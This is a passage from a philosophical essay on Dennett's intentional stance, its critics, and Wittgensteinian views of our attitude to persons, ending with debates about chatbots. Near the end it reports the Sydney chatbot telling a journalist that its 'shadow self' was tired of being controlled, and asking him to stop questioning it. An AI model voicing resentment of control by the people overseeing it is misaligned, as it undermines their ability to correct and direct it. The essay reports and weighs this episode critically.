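Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat so that it can also see whether people are shivering, understand them when they say they are cold, and work out from a map and a calendar that Winnipeg in December is likely to be freezing. It buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draughts around the windows. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and makes it more reasonable to say that its states are about heat and this room. Dennett thinks there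 is no point at which it suddenly acquires real beliefs, and that we differ from it only in degree, though enormously.

Two sympathetic readers disagreed about whether to call the simple thermostat intentional. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, compared doing so to counting 1 as a number, since excluding such trivial cases would only complicate the theory. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the stricter rule that we speak of beliefs and desires only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. That would exclude the simple thermostat, presumably because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. The rule could include the improved thermostat, which might respond in the same way to a shivering guest, a spoken complaint and a date on the calendar. I prefer the stricter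 rule because it explains why the simple thermostat's "beliefs" seem to add nothing to an account of what it does, while keeping Dennett's idea that the difference is one of degree.

Robert Nozick raised a different problem. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do from physics alone, as easily as an engineer predicts a thermostat. They would not need the intentional stance. If a believer is just something that an observer needs the stance to predict, we would be believers for one another but not for the Martians.

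Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. The broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Someone who doesn't know this doesn't understand why the market moved. Dennett also imagines a contest in which a human and a Martian overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, learning that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and will pick up some wine. Both predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way, and can't understand how the human got the answer from so little information.

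A Martian could reply that it can calculate what would have happened if the broker had ordered the shares by letter, or in any other way. But it would still have to notice what these alternatives have in common, which is that the broker wants the shares. I think this answers Nozick. The Martians are good enough at physics to make their predictions without using the pattern, but the pattern still exists.

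### Whether the stance answers to evidence

According to Dennett, we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact. He compares it with astrology, another strategy for predicting people, which anyone can adopt but which doesn't work. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) adds that people have become rich by selling astrological predictions but never by betting on them.

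This makes the intentional stance much more like an inference than the word "stance" suggests. Only the first of the four steps is a decision. After that, you infer what the computer believes from what it can detect, and predict what it will do from what it believes and wants. Its next move may then show that you were wrong.

Concluding that something is a believer also requires an inference, because its behaviour must be reliably predictable, including in situations that nobody has observed. If I have predicted a machine's behaviour for a month by treating it as an agent, I have evidence that I could go on doing so, but it may behave differently next month or in a different building. I need a reason to expect the pattern to continue, and the stance doesn't provide one. A natural place to look for one is in how the machine works.

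One difference from ordinary inference is that you can't tell from a failed prediction what to give up. You can always keep the stance by changing the beliefs and desires you assigned, as you might if the computer took your knight. But if you do this every time, you only describe what has happened and predict nothing, as the lectern example shows. Dennett thinks we can refute an interpretation by showing that its defenders need increasingly absurd stories to save it, such as that a woman thought a gun was unloaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. A fair test would therefore fix the beliefs and desires in advance and compare the predictions with those of a simpler rival. Formal versions of the stance let us calculate this comparison.

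The other difference is in what could make an attribution false. If I infer that a hidden state caused the computer to leave my knight alone, I could be wrong even if all my predictions come true, because something else may have caused its moves. If Dennett is right, I couldn't be wrong in that way when I say it wants to keep its rook. Most objections to him are attempts to show that I could be wrong in that way.

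### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett explains what he means by calling a pattern objective. He uses pictures of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. He adds different amounts of random noise. In some pictures the bars are clear, in others they are blurred, and in one they have disappeared.

Suppose you want to send someone an exact copy of a picture made of 900 black or white dots. You can always send it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. The picture has a pattern if a shorter description would also reproduce it exactly, and is random otherwise. This definition comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Dennett adds that the pattern is real whether or not anyone has found the shorter description.

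Information theory shows how much shorter the description can be. Suppose that noise has flipped a share *p* of the dots, turning black to white or white to black, and that the receiver already knows about the bars. The best code then needs about 900 × H(*p*) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The code saves space by using few bits on dots that are as expected. If 10% of the dots are flipped, each of the 810 normal dots takes about 0.15 bits and each of the 90 flipped dots takes about 3.3 bits, for a total of 422 bits. The table compares this with a simpler method, which is to write "bars, except for the following dots" and list the exceptions by number. Numbering 900 dots requires ten binary digits, so each exception needs ten bits.

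| Dots flipped | Listing the exceptions | Best code | Dot by dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 bits | 73 bits | 900 bits |
| 10% | 900 bits | 422 bits | 900 bits |
| 25% | 2,250 bits | 730 bits | 900 bits |
| 50% | 4,500 bits | 900 bits | 900 bits |

At 50% noise, knowing about the bars doesn't help, because each dot is as likely to be wrong as right. The pattern is gone, even though the picture began as a set of bars. At 25%, listing the exceptions takes far more bits than sending every dot, but the best code still saves 170 bits, so the bars are real by Dennett's definition. At 45%, the best code would save only about six bits, hardly enough to justify mentioning the bars.

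We usually don't need an exact copy of a pattern of dots. It may be enough to say "bars with 25% noise", and someone who bets on each dot using this will win three times out of four. Dennett thinks we describe people in the same way. When we say what someone believes and wants, we accept some mistakes because the description is short enough to use. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict they will duck, but you could never work this out by tracing the light from the brick to their eyes and the signals from their eyes to their muscles.

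Dennett uses the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, as an example. It has a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on next, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Some arrangements of cells, such as the five-cell "glider", move across the grid. In principle, one could build a computer out of such arrangements, using something like ten trillion cells, and program it to play chess. An observer could predict the computer's moves perfectly by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps, or fairly well by asking what a good chess player would do next.

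An observer of this world can see every cell and knows its only law, but may still not notice that anything is playing chess. So discovering an agent here doesn't mean discovering an unobserved cause. This favours an attitude-based account, but only up to a point, because the idea that the grid is playing chess is still a hypothesis that the next few moves could refute.

Two people may also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, but both predict her behaviour well. They agree about most things, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can treat her suicide as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Over the years, the two may be right about equally often. Dennett thinks that in that case there is no deeper fact about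 which of them has described her real beliefs.

Davidson also accepted that different interpretations can fit a person equally well, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement, because Brown and Jones make different predictions. His example seems to me to show only that their records so far may not settle the matter. Her suicide is a much more important fact about her than what she orders for dinner, and an interpretation that treats both failures as noise leaves out something most of us want to know.

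The definition also sets a low standard, because a description only has to be shorter than the dot-by-dot version, and many descriptions could be. For the lectern, "it stays where it is" is about as short as a description can get, so adding beliefs and desires makes it longer. For a machine that is easy to predict as an agent, treating it as one should work better than a short account of its design, not just better than tracing every electron.

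### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that would be easy to predict by treating it as an agent but has "the intelligence of a toaster". A large team of programmers would write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores these conversations. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, it finds those that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

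For an hour, the machine will respond sensibly to whatever you say. You could predict its answers quite well by supposing that it has Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires. But it only searches a list, and the programmers did all the thinking in advance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Dennett also tells a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at the same time, with white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Both opponents can predict his moves by assuming that he wants to win and sees what a very good player would see, but he needn't know anything about strategy.

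An obvious objection is that Block's machine is impossible. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the programmers would have to consider 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Dennett told Block that he would therefore add the condition that an intelligent system has to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition. He also points out that the new condition is about how the machine works inside, which he wanted to show was relevant.

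*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One easily found difference in behaviour is that the stored conversations run out after an hour. But Block had already replied that people's conversations also run out, because people die, and that the programmers could prepare for a conversation of any given length.

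I think Block is right about the definition. His example is a weaker objection to using predictions as evidence, because the size of the list helps us rule it out. A machine that fits on a desk and can talk sensibly for an hour about anything isn't using a complete list of conversations. It might still combine a smaller list with some tricks, which Block suggests could be enough to imitate an ordinary, easily distracted person. So we would want to know how the machine produces its answers before we credited it with beliefs. Many chess programs play their opening moves from a stored list and then start calculating. Opponents may predict both kinds of move equally well, but only the calculated moves come from anything like weighing one move against another.

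Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without working as we do. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but process information very differently, and thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument excludes one way of producing sensible behaviour but leaves most others open.

### Agents who make mistakes

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stephen Stich (2011) argues that everyday psychology doesn't treat people as perfectly rational. In one of his examples, a boy at a lemonade stand gives you two cents too little in change for your quarter. You probably assume that he isn't very good at arithmetic yet, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat you. If an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, it can't get a sum wrong. It also can't forget to allow for the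 gravity of an asteroid visible through the window, as an astronaut does in another of Stich's examples.

Stich thinks Dennett wavers between two possible replies. Dennett could say that everyday talk of beliefs stops working when people are irrational, so that we must switch to another stance. This is implausible, because we easily describe mistakes in arithmetic. Or he could allow imperfect agents, with limited memory or poor reasoning, and look for the one whose behaviour best predicts the boy's. Dennett once compared this to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves. He later accepted that we learn many generalisations about how people go wrong, but insisted that these rest on a framework that assumes rationality.

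McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* supports the more tolerant reply. He points out that we can predict when a slow alarm clock will ring without knowing what is wrong inside it, so we don't always need physics to predict what a faulty device will do. Similarly, we can often predict people's mistakes from their false beliefs, or from their stubborn pursuit of a minor goal at the expense of a major one.

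Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, go further and deny that these predictions depend on assuming rationality. If a chess player always falls for the same kind of attack by a knight, you can set a trap for him without knowing how good the rest of his reasoning is. You can also predict that the Moon will look larger to your friends when it is near the horizon, though this has nothing to do with what they ought to believe. They think we need a reliable connection between people's mental states and what they do next.

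This is convincing when we have seen the same thing happen many times, but less so in a chess position that nobody has played before. I may know that players generally do what they intend, but to find out what this player intends, I have to work out what would be a good move. The intentional stance is most useful in new situations like this one.

Dennett's other reason for assuming rationality is that natural selection has designed us to believe what we should. Stich objects that evolution favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that gets sick from a food once and then avoids everything that looks like it will miss a lot of good food, but it may live longer than an animal with more accurate beliefs. A machine has no such evolutionary history, so any reason to expect it to be rational would have to come from its design or training.

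Stich proposes that we measure people against ourselves rather than against an ideal. When we say that the boy believes something, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it. That is why we can easily describe mistakes that we might make, but don't know how to describe very strange ones. The two accounts differ over a machine that we can predict well as an agent but whose errors are unlike any human being's. On Dennett's account, it has beliefs provided that some interpretation predicts both its successes and its errors, whereas on Stich's we may have no good way to say what it believes, however well we predict it.

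### The demand for inner causes

Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, much as sentences correspond to marks on a page. On his view, the pattern we see in someone's behaviour is a blurred version of a cleaner pattern inside them. Dennett calls this "industrial-strength" realism and compares it to the program that made his pictures by producing perfect bars and then adding noise.

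He replies that clean patterns can come from messy processes. To show this, he made another set of pictures by scattering dots more densely around five places in each row, with no sharp edges. He then repeatedly chose three dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Eventually bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no part of the process contained a bar. In the same way, beliefs may look sharp and separate because we report them in separate sentences, while what happens in the brain is much less tidy.

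Dennett accepts that the brain might contain sentence-like structures. In *True Believers*, he even expects some version of this idea to turn out true, because a finite brain must have some efficient way to represent an almost unlimited number of things. But he thinks this is a separate empirical claim. Even if it proved false, we could still predict people's behaviour from their beliefs as successfully as before.

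Fodor and Lepore respond that taking a stance can't create a fact. Whether forests have the function of preventing soil erosion doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and we can't give them that function by telling a story about a Tree Fairy who wants to save the soil. This is a good argument against the view that beliefs exist because we attribute them. It is weaker against Dennett's view in *Real Patterns* that the pattern is there before anyone takes the stance.

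Dennett admits that we would be shaken to discover that some "people" were puppets, remotely controlled by Martians. Stich asks why we would be, if being a believer is just a matter of being predictable, since the puppets are as predictable as before. He concludes that the concept of belief we use when we hold people responsible isn't merely a tool for prediction.

Dennett could reply that the pattern is real but belongs to the Martians, just as the good chess in Block's story belongs to the grandmasters. If we blocked the signal, the puppets would stop. This reply seems right to me, but it relies on facts about what causes the behaviour. We can't work out whose beliefs and desires we are describing just from how well we can predict the behaviour we observe.

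For a machine, Fodor's requirement is much stricter than Block's. Suppose a chess program keeps bringing its queen out early, and you beat it by assuming it believes this is a good idea. If its programmers find no instruction or stored evaluation that corresponds to this belief, only a tendency that results from many other parts of the program, Fodor has to say that the program doesn't have the belief, while Dennett can say that it does. A moderate position would require the right kind of inner process to cause the behaviour, but not a separate inner item for each belief, which would still exclude both the puppets and Block's list. Researchers who look for goals and beliefs inside language models have to decide which of these requirements they are testing.

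### Real and as-if intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A belief about Paris has it, and so does the word "Paris". John Searle argued that Dennett's approach erases the difference between things that really have intentionality and things that we merely describe as if they had it. For example, we can say that a dry lawn is thirsty, but the lawn doesn't want water. Searle also thought that words and machines have only the intentionality we give them by using them, whereas our thoughts have their own.

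One objection to the intentional stance is that a system may lack the mental states we attribute to it to predict its behaviour. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese so well that his answers look like a native speaker's. In a similar example from Block, a small man inside a robot reads a manual, written in Chinese, that describes how your mind works. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the man works out from the manual that you would make the sound "Heraclitus", and he makes the robot produce it. He doesn't understand the question or the answer. We can easily predict the robot's behaviour by supposing that it admires Heraclitus, but it isn't obvious that anything in the robot does.

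Dennett replies that nothing has the kind of intentionality that Searle reserves for us. People design machines for certain purposes, and natural selection designed people, so the meaning of our own states is derived too. Fodor disagreed with Searle about much else but agreed with him about artefacts. Fodor and Lepore suspect that Dennett's reply is circular, because he explains our purposes by what "Mother Nature" had in mind, and Mother Nature has a mind only in a manner of speaking.

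A defender of Dennett can drop the appeal to Mother Nature and return to the thermostat example. Searle's lawn is a poor comparison for a machine that can find its charger in an unfamiliar building, ask for directions and postpone a job because its battery is low. Calling the lawn "thirsty" adds almost nothing to calling it "dry", whereas saying that the machine "wants to recharge" lets us predict what it will do in many places where nobody has watched it. If as-if wanting differs from real wanting, Searle has to say what else a machine would need in order to really want something.

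Searle answered that a machine would need the causal powers of a brain to have beliefs and desires, and that running a program doesn't provide those powers. We know that brains have them because each of us has a brain and knows what it is like to think. This returns us to the argument from analogy, which is weak when applied to anything that isn't built like us. On Searle's view, we could predict a machine perfectly by treating it as an agent even if it had no beliefs or desires, and further successful predictions wouldn't help us find out whether it had any.

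## Wittgenstein, Strawson and Cavell on our attitude to persons

Dennett and Searle disagree about what would make it true that a machine has beliefs, but both think an observer could be right or wrong about whether it does. Wittgenstein thought that our ordinary relation to other people is a way of responding to them as people, not a view that could be right or wrong. We form beliefs about what they think and feel only against that background.

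### An attitude towards a soul

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks whether someone who believes that a friend is suffering also believes that the friend isn't an automaton. He answers that it would go against the grain to use the word "believe" in both cases. If the friend is sick, you could discover that he is comfortable after all, and his family might be glad to hear it. It is much harder to think of anyone who would learn something from hearing that he isn't an automaton. At most, they would learn that he always behaves like a human being and doesn't sometimes behave like a machine. Wittgenstein says that his attitude towards the friend is an attitude towards a soul, and adds, "I am not of the opinion that he has a soul."

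The word "soul" needn't suggest anything religious. It translates the German *Seele*, which can also mean "mind", and Wittgenstein wrote elsewhere that one could speak of an attitude towards a human instead.

Säätelä explains in *Human Beings and Automatons* how such an attitude differs from an opinion. We can usually put an opinion into words, whereas the attitude shows in what we do, often in ways we couldn't describe. For example, you lower your voice at the bedside of a friend in pain and wince when he tries to sit up. You could change your opinion about his pain without otherwise changing, but to lose the attitude you would have to become a different sort of person. An opinion can also be wrong, but Wittgenstein asked what an error in the attitude would even look like.

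Wittgenstein held that the attitude comes before the opinion, though not earlier in time, whether in childhood or in the brain. Raimond Gaita, quoted by Säätelä, calls the attitude a condition for mental words to make sense when applied to someone. If your friend groans, you may wonder whether he is exaggerating, but only because you already hear the groan as something that can express pain. Techio, in *Seeing Souls*, points out that if you had good reason to suspect that the figure in the bed was a machine, it would make no sense to argue about whether he was faking. Wittgenstein compares a stone with a wriggling fly. We can't see how the idea of pain could apply to the stone, but with the fly the difficulty disappears at once.

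Peter Winch calls the relation between the attitude and its object "internal". Roughly, explaining what a person is, unlike explaining what a stone is, requires mentioning pity, gratitude, conversation and the other ways people respond to one another.

Wittgenstein also describes an experiment. Alone in your room, you can imagine that other people are automatons, going about their business with fixed looks as if in a trance. He then suggests trying this in the street, by watching some children and telling yourself that all their liveliness is "mere automatism". He expects that either the words will become meaningless or you will give yourself an uncanny feeling. He compares seeing people as automatons to seeing the crossed bars of a window as a swastika, which you can do for a moment but can't keep up.

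The example supports the claim that our treating the children as alive doesn't depend on an opinion we hold on evidence, since we can easily suspend an opinion for a few minutes to see what follows. It doesn't prove that the children have minds. The thought that they are automatons could be hard to keep in mind and still be true, just as it is hard to keep in mind while walking that the ground is moving round the sun. Wittgenstein thought that even adopting the opposite opinion might change little. I might learn in a physiology lesson that human beings are automatons and still treat my friends exactly as before.

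### Suspending the attitude, and refusing it

Strawson examines the reactions that make up such an attitude. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will feel resentment only in the second case. My resentment is about what he meant by it, so it already involves taking him to have goals and beliefs.

Strawson describes two kinds of explanation that can dispel resentment. I may learn that the man was trying to help me and didn't see my hand. I then stop resenting him, but I still treat him as someone who could have wronged me and who might now apologise. Or someone may tell me that he is only a child, wasn't himself, has been under great strain, or acted from a compulsion. These explanations give me reason to see him differently, and perhaps to take the objective attitude and simply manage him. We sometimes take that attitude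 to ordinary adults too, as a refuge from the strains of involvement, for policy reasons, or out of curiosity.

Strawson drew this distinction to argue that resentment can be deserved even if determinism is true, that is, even if earlier causes fix everything we do. We excuse a child because the child can't yet take part fully in adult relationships, not because the child's actions have causes. Determinism doesn't imply that everyone is unable to take part in such relationships. Strawson also doubted that we could give up the participant attitude altogether.

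Cavell was more worried about people who do give it up. He thought that knowing about another person's pain isn't enough, because the pain "makes a claim upon me" and I have to do or reveal something in response, which he called acknowledgement. If the woman running for the bus fell and cut her knee, a passer-by might be certain that she was in pain and still walk on. The passer-by isn't missing any information but, in Cavell's terms, is avoiding or denying her. His main example is Othello, who has all the evidence he could need that Desdemona is faithful and still can't accept it.

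Cavell calls the failure to see people as people "soul-blindness". As Techio explains, he compares it to seeing only the duck in a well-known drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Someone who does this can see every line of the rabbit, but misses it because they see the drawing as a duck. Similarly, another person's body doesn't hide her suffering, but I may fail to see it because I see her as a nuisance or a case.

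Techio argues against Strawson that people have abandoned the participant attitude towards whole groups of others, so it can't be as secure as Strawson suggests. We may call such conduct inhuman, but Cavell replies that "only a human being can behave inhumanly". The possibility of abandoning the attitude also poses a difficulty for followers of Wittgenstein who think that behaviour settles whether someone is in pain, because a person can see all the behaviour and still refuse to respond to it.

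Cavell also holds people more responsible for their attitude to others than Wittgenstein does. If nobody chooses the attitude towards a soul, it seems odd to blame anyone for lacking it. The two views may still be compatible. Nobody decides to see children in general as alive, but people do decide whether to look away from a particular child, and enough of these decisions could change how they see children.

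### How this differs from Dennett's stance

A chess player can drop the intentional stance when the game ends, or sooner if it stops yielding good predictions. The attitudes that Wittgenstein, Strawson and Cavell describe can't be dropped in this way. If a friend keeps surprising you, you have been predicting him badly, but you have no reason to stop treating him as a person.

A remark by the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, which Cerbone quotes in *All Souls*, illustrates the difference. Levinas thought we can't meet another human being without greeting them in some way, since even refusing to greet someone is a response to them. Cerbone adds that he can neither greet nor refuse to greet his favourite coffee mug. Predicting a chess computer's moves is more like dealing with the mug than meeting a person, however many beliefs the player attributes to the computer.

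Dennett allowed in 1969 that our concept of a person might one day become obsolete. Anyone who adopts a stance because it is useful has to allow for this, since someone could always find a better method of prediction. Wittgenstein's physiology lesson suggests that no such discovery would lead us to stop treating our friends as people. But Dennett's method has the advantage of giving an observer a way to test something unfamiliar, such as a strange machine. Wittgenstein, Strawson and Cavell start from relations that already exist between people and give no such procedure.

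### Masters who see their slaves as machines

Norman Malcolm, who attended Wittgenstein's lectures, reported an example from them in 1954. A tribe believes that its slaves are automatons with no feelings. The slaves have human bodies, behave like their masters and speak the same language. When a slave is fatally injured and screams in agony, the masters don't look away in horror, just as they wouldn't if the ceiling fell on a printing press.

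The masters can see the wound and hear the screams, and they predict the slaves' behaviour as well as anyone. Malcolm concluded that their attitude differs from ours even though they believe and expect the same things. But if an attitude can't be mistaken, it seems to follow that the masters aren't mistaken about their slaves. Most people would see this as a good reason to reject the view.

One reply is that the example makes less sense than it seems to. Säätelä cites David Cockburn, who thinks that anyone who finds it clear has failed to appreciate how extraordinary it is. In daily life, a master would ask a slave where the axe is and look where she tells him, warn her about the ice, and notice when she is lying. It is hard to describe this while insisting that he reacts to her exactly as he would to a printing press. Cerbone adds that if a wriggling fly is enough for us to make sense of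 pain, these slaves are more than enough, and he finds it hard to see how Wittgenstein could take the example seriously.

Another reply is that real slave owners weren't like this. Cavell thought that they knew, or all but knew, that their slaves were human beings, and that we say otherwise because the truth is too uncomfortable. Cerbone notes that much of the pleasure and power of owning slaves came from being able to make the slaves feel that power. He says something similar of the Nazis, who as far as he can tell never denied that their victims felt pain, and whose cruelty depended on their feeling it. If Cavell is right, these people knew that their victims were human beings but refused to acknowledge it.

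This is plausible as history, but it doesn't help with Malcolm's tribe, whose members sincerely deny that the slaves feel anything. William Brenner, another commentator on the example, says it is a fact that the slaves sometimes suffer, and even that the masters know it. Yet he denies that the masters are mistaken when they insist that the slaves are automatons. Cerbone can't see how these claims can be consistent.

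Cerbone then asks whether brain research could settle the matter. Suppose that a certain region of the masters' brains becomes active when they report pain, but in the slaves only the half of that region that controls movement does. Suppose also that curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles, stops the slaves from reporting pain but doesn't affect the masters' reports. This would be evidence that the slaves' "pain" is only bodily movement, but it wouldn't entitle anyone to enslave them. If the research instead showed that the slaves feel pain just as the masters do, the slaves would probably resent having had to wait for scientific confirmation.

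That resentment would be reasonable, but the research would still be relevant. Whether the slaves feel pain is a separate question from how the masters ought to treat them. When the masters say that the slaves feel nothing, they are expressing a false opinion. Their lack of horror is a terrible failing rather than a false opinion, and more information might not cure it. This seems the best answer to the objection, because it lets us say that the masters are both mistaken and heartless. But it makes a concession, since calling their opinion false requires a standard of truth that doesn't come from anyone's attitude.

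Critics have also complained that Wittgenstein's view makes minds depend on observers. Säätelä denies this, but he also writes that the attitude is "constitutive of the object", which sounds like agreement with the critics. The two claims are consistent if the second is about our concept of a person. If nobody measured things, there would be no concept of a metre, but a mountain's height in metres doesn't depend on who is looking at it. Similarly, we might have no concept of a person if we didn't respond to one another as we do, but the tribe's slaves are people whatever their masters feel. On this reading, Wittgenstein's view explains how we come to have the concept, but not which unfamiliar things it applies to.

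### Talking to chatbots

Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein disagree about whether anyone has, or could have, an attitude towards a soul when talking to a chatbot.

Williams (2025) discusses people who grieve for a chatbot. According to Beran (2026), in *Alone Together*, Williams argues that relating to a chatbot as a person is only a derivative or "parasitic" case of our attitude to persons. A child's concern for a doll seems similarly derivative. A child can call a doll hungry because people get hungry, and nobody could learn what hunger is from dolls alone.

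Beran spent a long time asking ChatGPT for music with a quality he calls "melancholic euphoria", giving a song by the band Stereolab as an example. ChatGPT replied that the song combined upbeat elements with haunting undertones, and an early version recommended Radiohead's "Karma Police", which seemed to him to miss the point. He admits that a friend might have made an equally bad suggestion, and that he couldn't have defined the phrase for a friend either. But he would have laughed at the friend and kept trying, whereas with ChatGPT he got bored and gave up.

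Beran puts this down to trust. Following Olli Lagerspetz, he treats trust as part of the web of our attitudes to one another rather than as a feeling. Friends trust each other to mean something even when neither can say exactly what, so they can carry on a conversation that would otherwise break down. Beran says that we don't yet have the concepts or imagination to adopt an attitude towards a soul with chatbots, though trust could perhaps develop. He doesn't conclude that they lack minds. His evidence is one person's experience of an unusually vague request, and he mentions that in another conversation ChatGPT introduced him to a musician he loves.

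In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that in a conversation with a language model, only people decide whether an answer is correct, only they are accountable for what happens, and an answer has no standing until someone takes it up. To make a commitment, a speaker must be open to challenge and bear the consequences of breaking it. In Fenoglio's view, no improvement in a model's behaviour can show that it meets this condition, because the condition concerns the model's place in a social practice, not its abilities.

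Apologies are a good test of this argument, since they belong to what Strawson calls the participant attitude. If the man who trod on my hand apologises, he accepts responsibility and I can forgive him. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz say that chatbots produce the words of an apology because people say such things, and that there are reasons to doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can apologise. If they can't, part of the participant attitude doesn't apply to them, but it doesn't follow that they have no goals. Small children can't make a full moral apology either, yet they want things. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the standing he thinks it now lacks.

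### Meeting a mind in a shared world

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan treats agency and consciousness separately in *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024). He says that a simple chatbot plays the part of someone with beliefs, because it can't check its words against the world and correct them. Once it can search the web or look through a camera, we can speak of its beliefs more literally. He thinks the gap between pretending to have goals and really having them can become very small, because a system that carries out a plan for a user may send real emails and make real purchases.

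Shanahan thinks that consciousness requires much more. We learned to talk about it among people who live together, pass things to one another, and flinch when someone else touches something hot. So we can raise the question about an unfamiliar being only if we could, in principle, meet it in a world we share. A diver can easily meet an octopus in this way, by following it around, looking it in the eye and putting new objects within its reach. He recalls that many people's attitudes to octopuses have changed, partly because of divers' reports and partly because of research on octopus behaviour and nervous systems. In 2022, the British parliament recognised octopuses in law as sentient.

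Shanahan also imagines a featureless white cube that astronauts find on the Moon. Scientists discover that it is simulating a world with an agent inside, and engineers build a way for people to enter that world and interact with the agent. Being able to interact with the agent makes it worth asking whether it is conscious, but doesn't show that it is. On his view, a chatbot that only exchanges text isn't a candidate for consciousness, whereas a robot or a character in a virtual world might be. People who spent a lot of time with such a being might come to treat it and talk about it as conscious, and scientists would study how it works. Once society had settled on a way of talking about it, there would be no hidden fact left to discover. The philosopher Hilary Putnam came close to this position in 1964, when he wrote that the question whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision".

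Meeting a language model in this way would be strange even if it had a body. Shanahan describes it as playing many possible characters at once, because the conversation could continue in many ways at each point. A user can go back to an earlier point and get a different reply, perhaps from a different character. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) objects that asking whether "the AI" feels or intends anything already assumes a single subject. That is a problem for any attitude-based account of chatbots, since an attitude has to be towards someone or something in particular.

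Shanahan considers the objection that his view leads to relativism. Suppose a community agreed that chatbots suffer and began to put their welfare before that of other human beings. He says we wouldn't have to accept this. Wittgenstein thought that people who share a language agree in how they live and not just in their opinions, and we can try to bring talk of consciousness back to the human life it came from. But Malcolm's tribe raises the same difficulty in reverse. The masters agree with one another, spend every day with their slaves, and might know all about how the slaves' bodies work. If truth is only agreement among informed people, it is unclear how Shanahan could say the masters are wrong, unless the slaves' agreement is needed too.

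### The automaton in the garden

In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), Cavell tells a story about visiting a craftsman and his friend. O'Connor's *In the Craftsman's Garden* (2024) retells it to ask how we should respond to a chatbot. On each visit, the craftsman shows that the friend is an automaton by taking off its glove or hat, or by cutting open its chest. It becomes more lifelike each time, until the cut reveals what look like real organs instead of machinery. On the next visit, the friend sees the knife, fights back and cries out that it hurts too much.

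The craftsman could snap his fingers, make the friend go still, and boast that he had built in all the struggling and shouting. Cavell imagines replying that the craftsman is a fool who has built in too much and given the body a real soul. In another ending he imagines, Cavell has learned to think of the friend as having only "pain", in quotation marks, when the craftsman turns the knife on Cavell and finds clockwork inside him. Cavell must then conclude either that he himself has only "pain", or that the friend may have pain.

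O'Connor compares the friend to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that talked for about two hours with the journalist Kevin Roose in February 2023. Sydney asked Roose to stop questioning it and to respect its boundaries, but he carried on. She argues that Sydney was unlike a doll, which in Cavell's words "has no voice in its own history". A doll can't object to the story a child tells about it, but Sydney rejected Roose's description of it as a chatbot and gave a different account of itself.

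She admits that the comparison fails in one important respect, because Cavell responds to a body that twists away from a knife, and Sydney had no body. She replies that what matters is that we wonder, since doubt about what is going on inside Sydney is already the problem of other minds. In her view, we don't need certainty, and we should have a good reason before we ignore a "no".

Sydney's protests are weak evidence of how it felt, however. Roose had asked it to imagine a "shadow self", the part of themselves that people hide from the world, and it said that its shadow self was tired of being controlled. O'Connor points out that it said similar things later, after they had dropped that subject. But a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so the earlier answer could have shaped the later ones. She may still be right about how to act under uncertainty. Someone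 who stops when a chatbot asks usually loses very little, and avoids the habit of ignoring people who say no.

### Moral standing from relationships

The philosophers of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel give relational accounts of moral standing, on which it arises from how we relate to a thing. We can therefore ask how to treat a robot without first solving the problem of other minds. This reverses the usual assumption that we should find out whether something can feel or think before deciding how to treat it. Beran reports that in 2024 they criticised the debate about ChatGPT for treating language and technology merely as instruments, and for relying on a doubtful distinction between appearance and reality. Without that distinction, it would be harder to dismiss a chatbot as only seeming to be someone.

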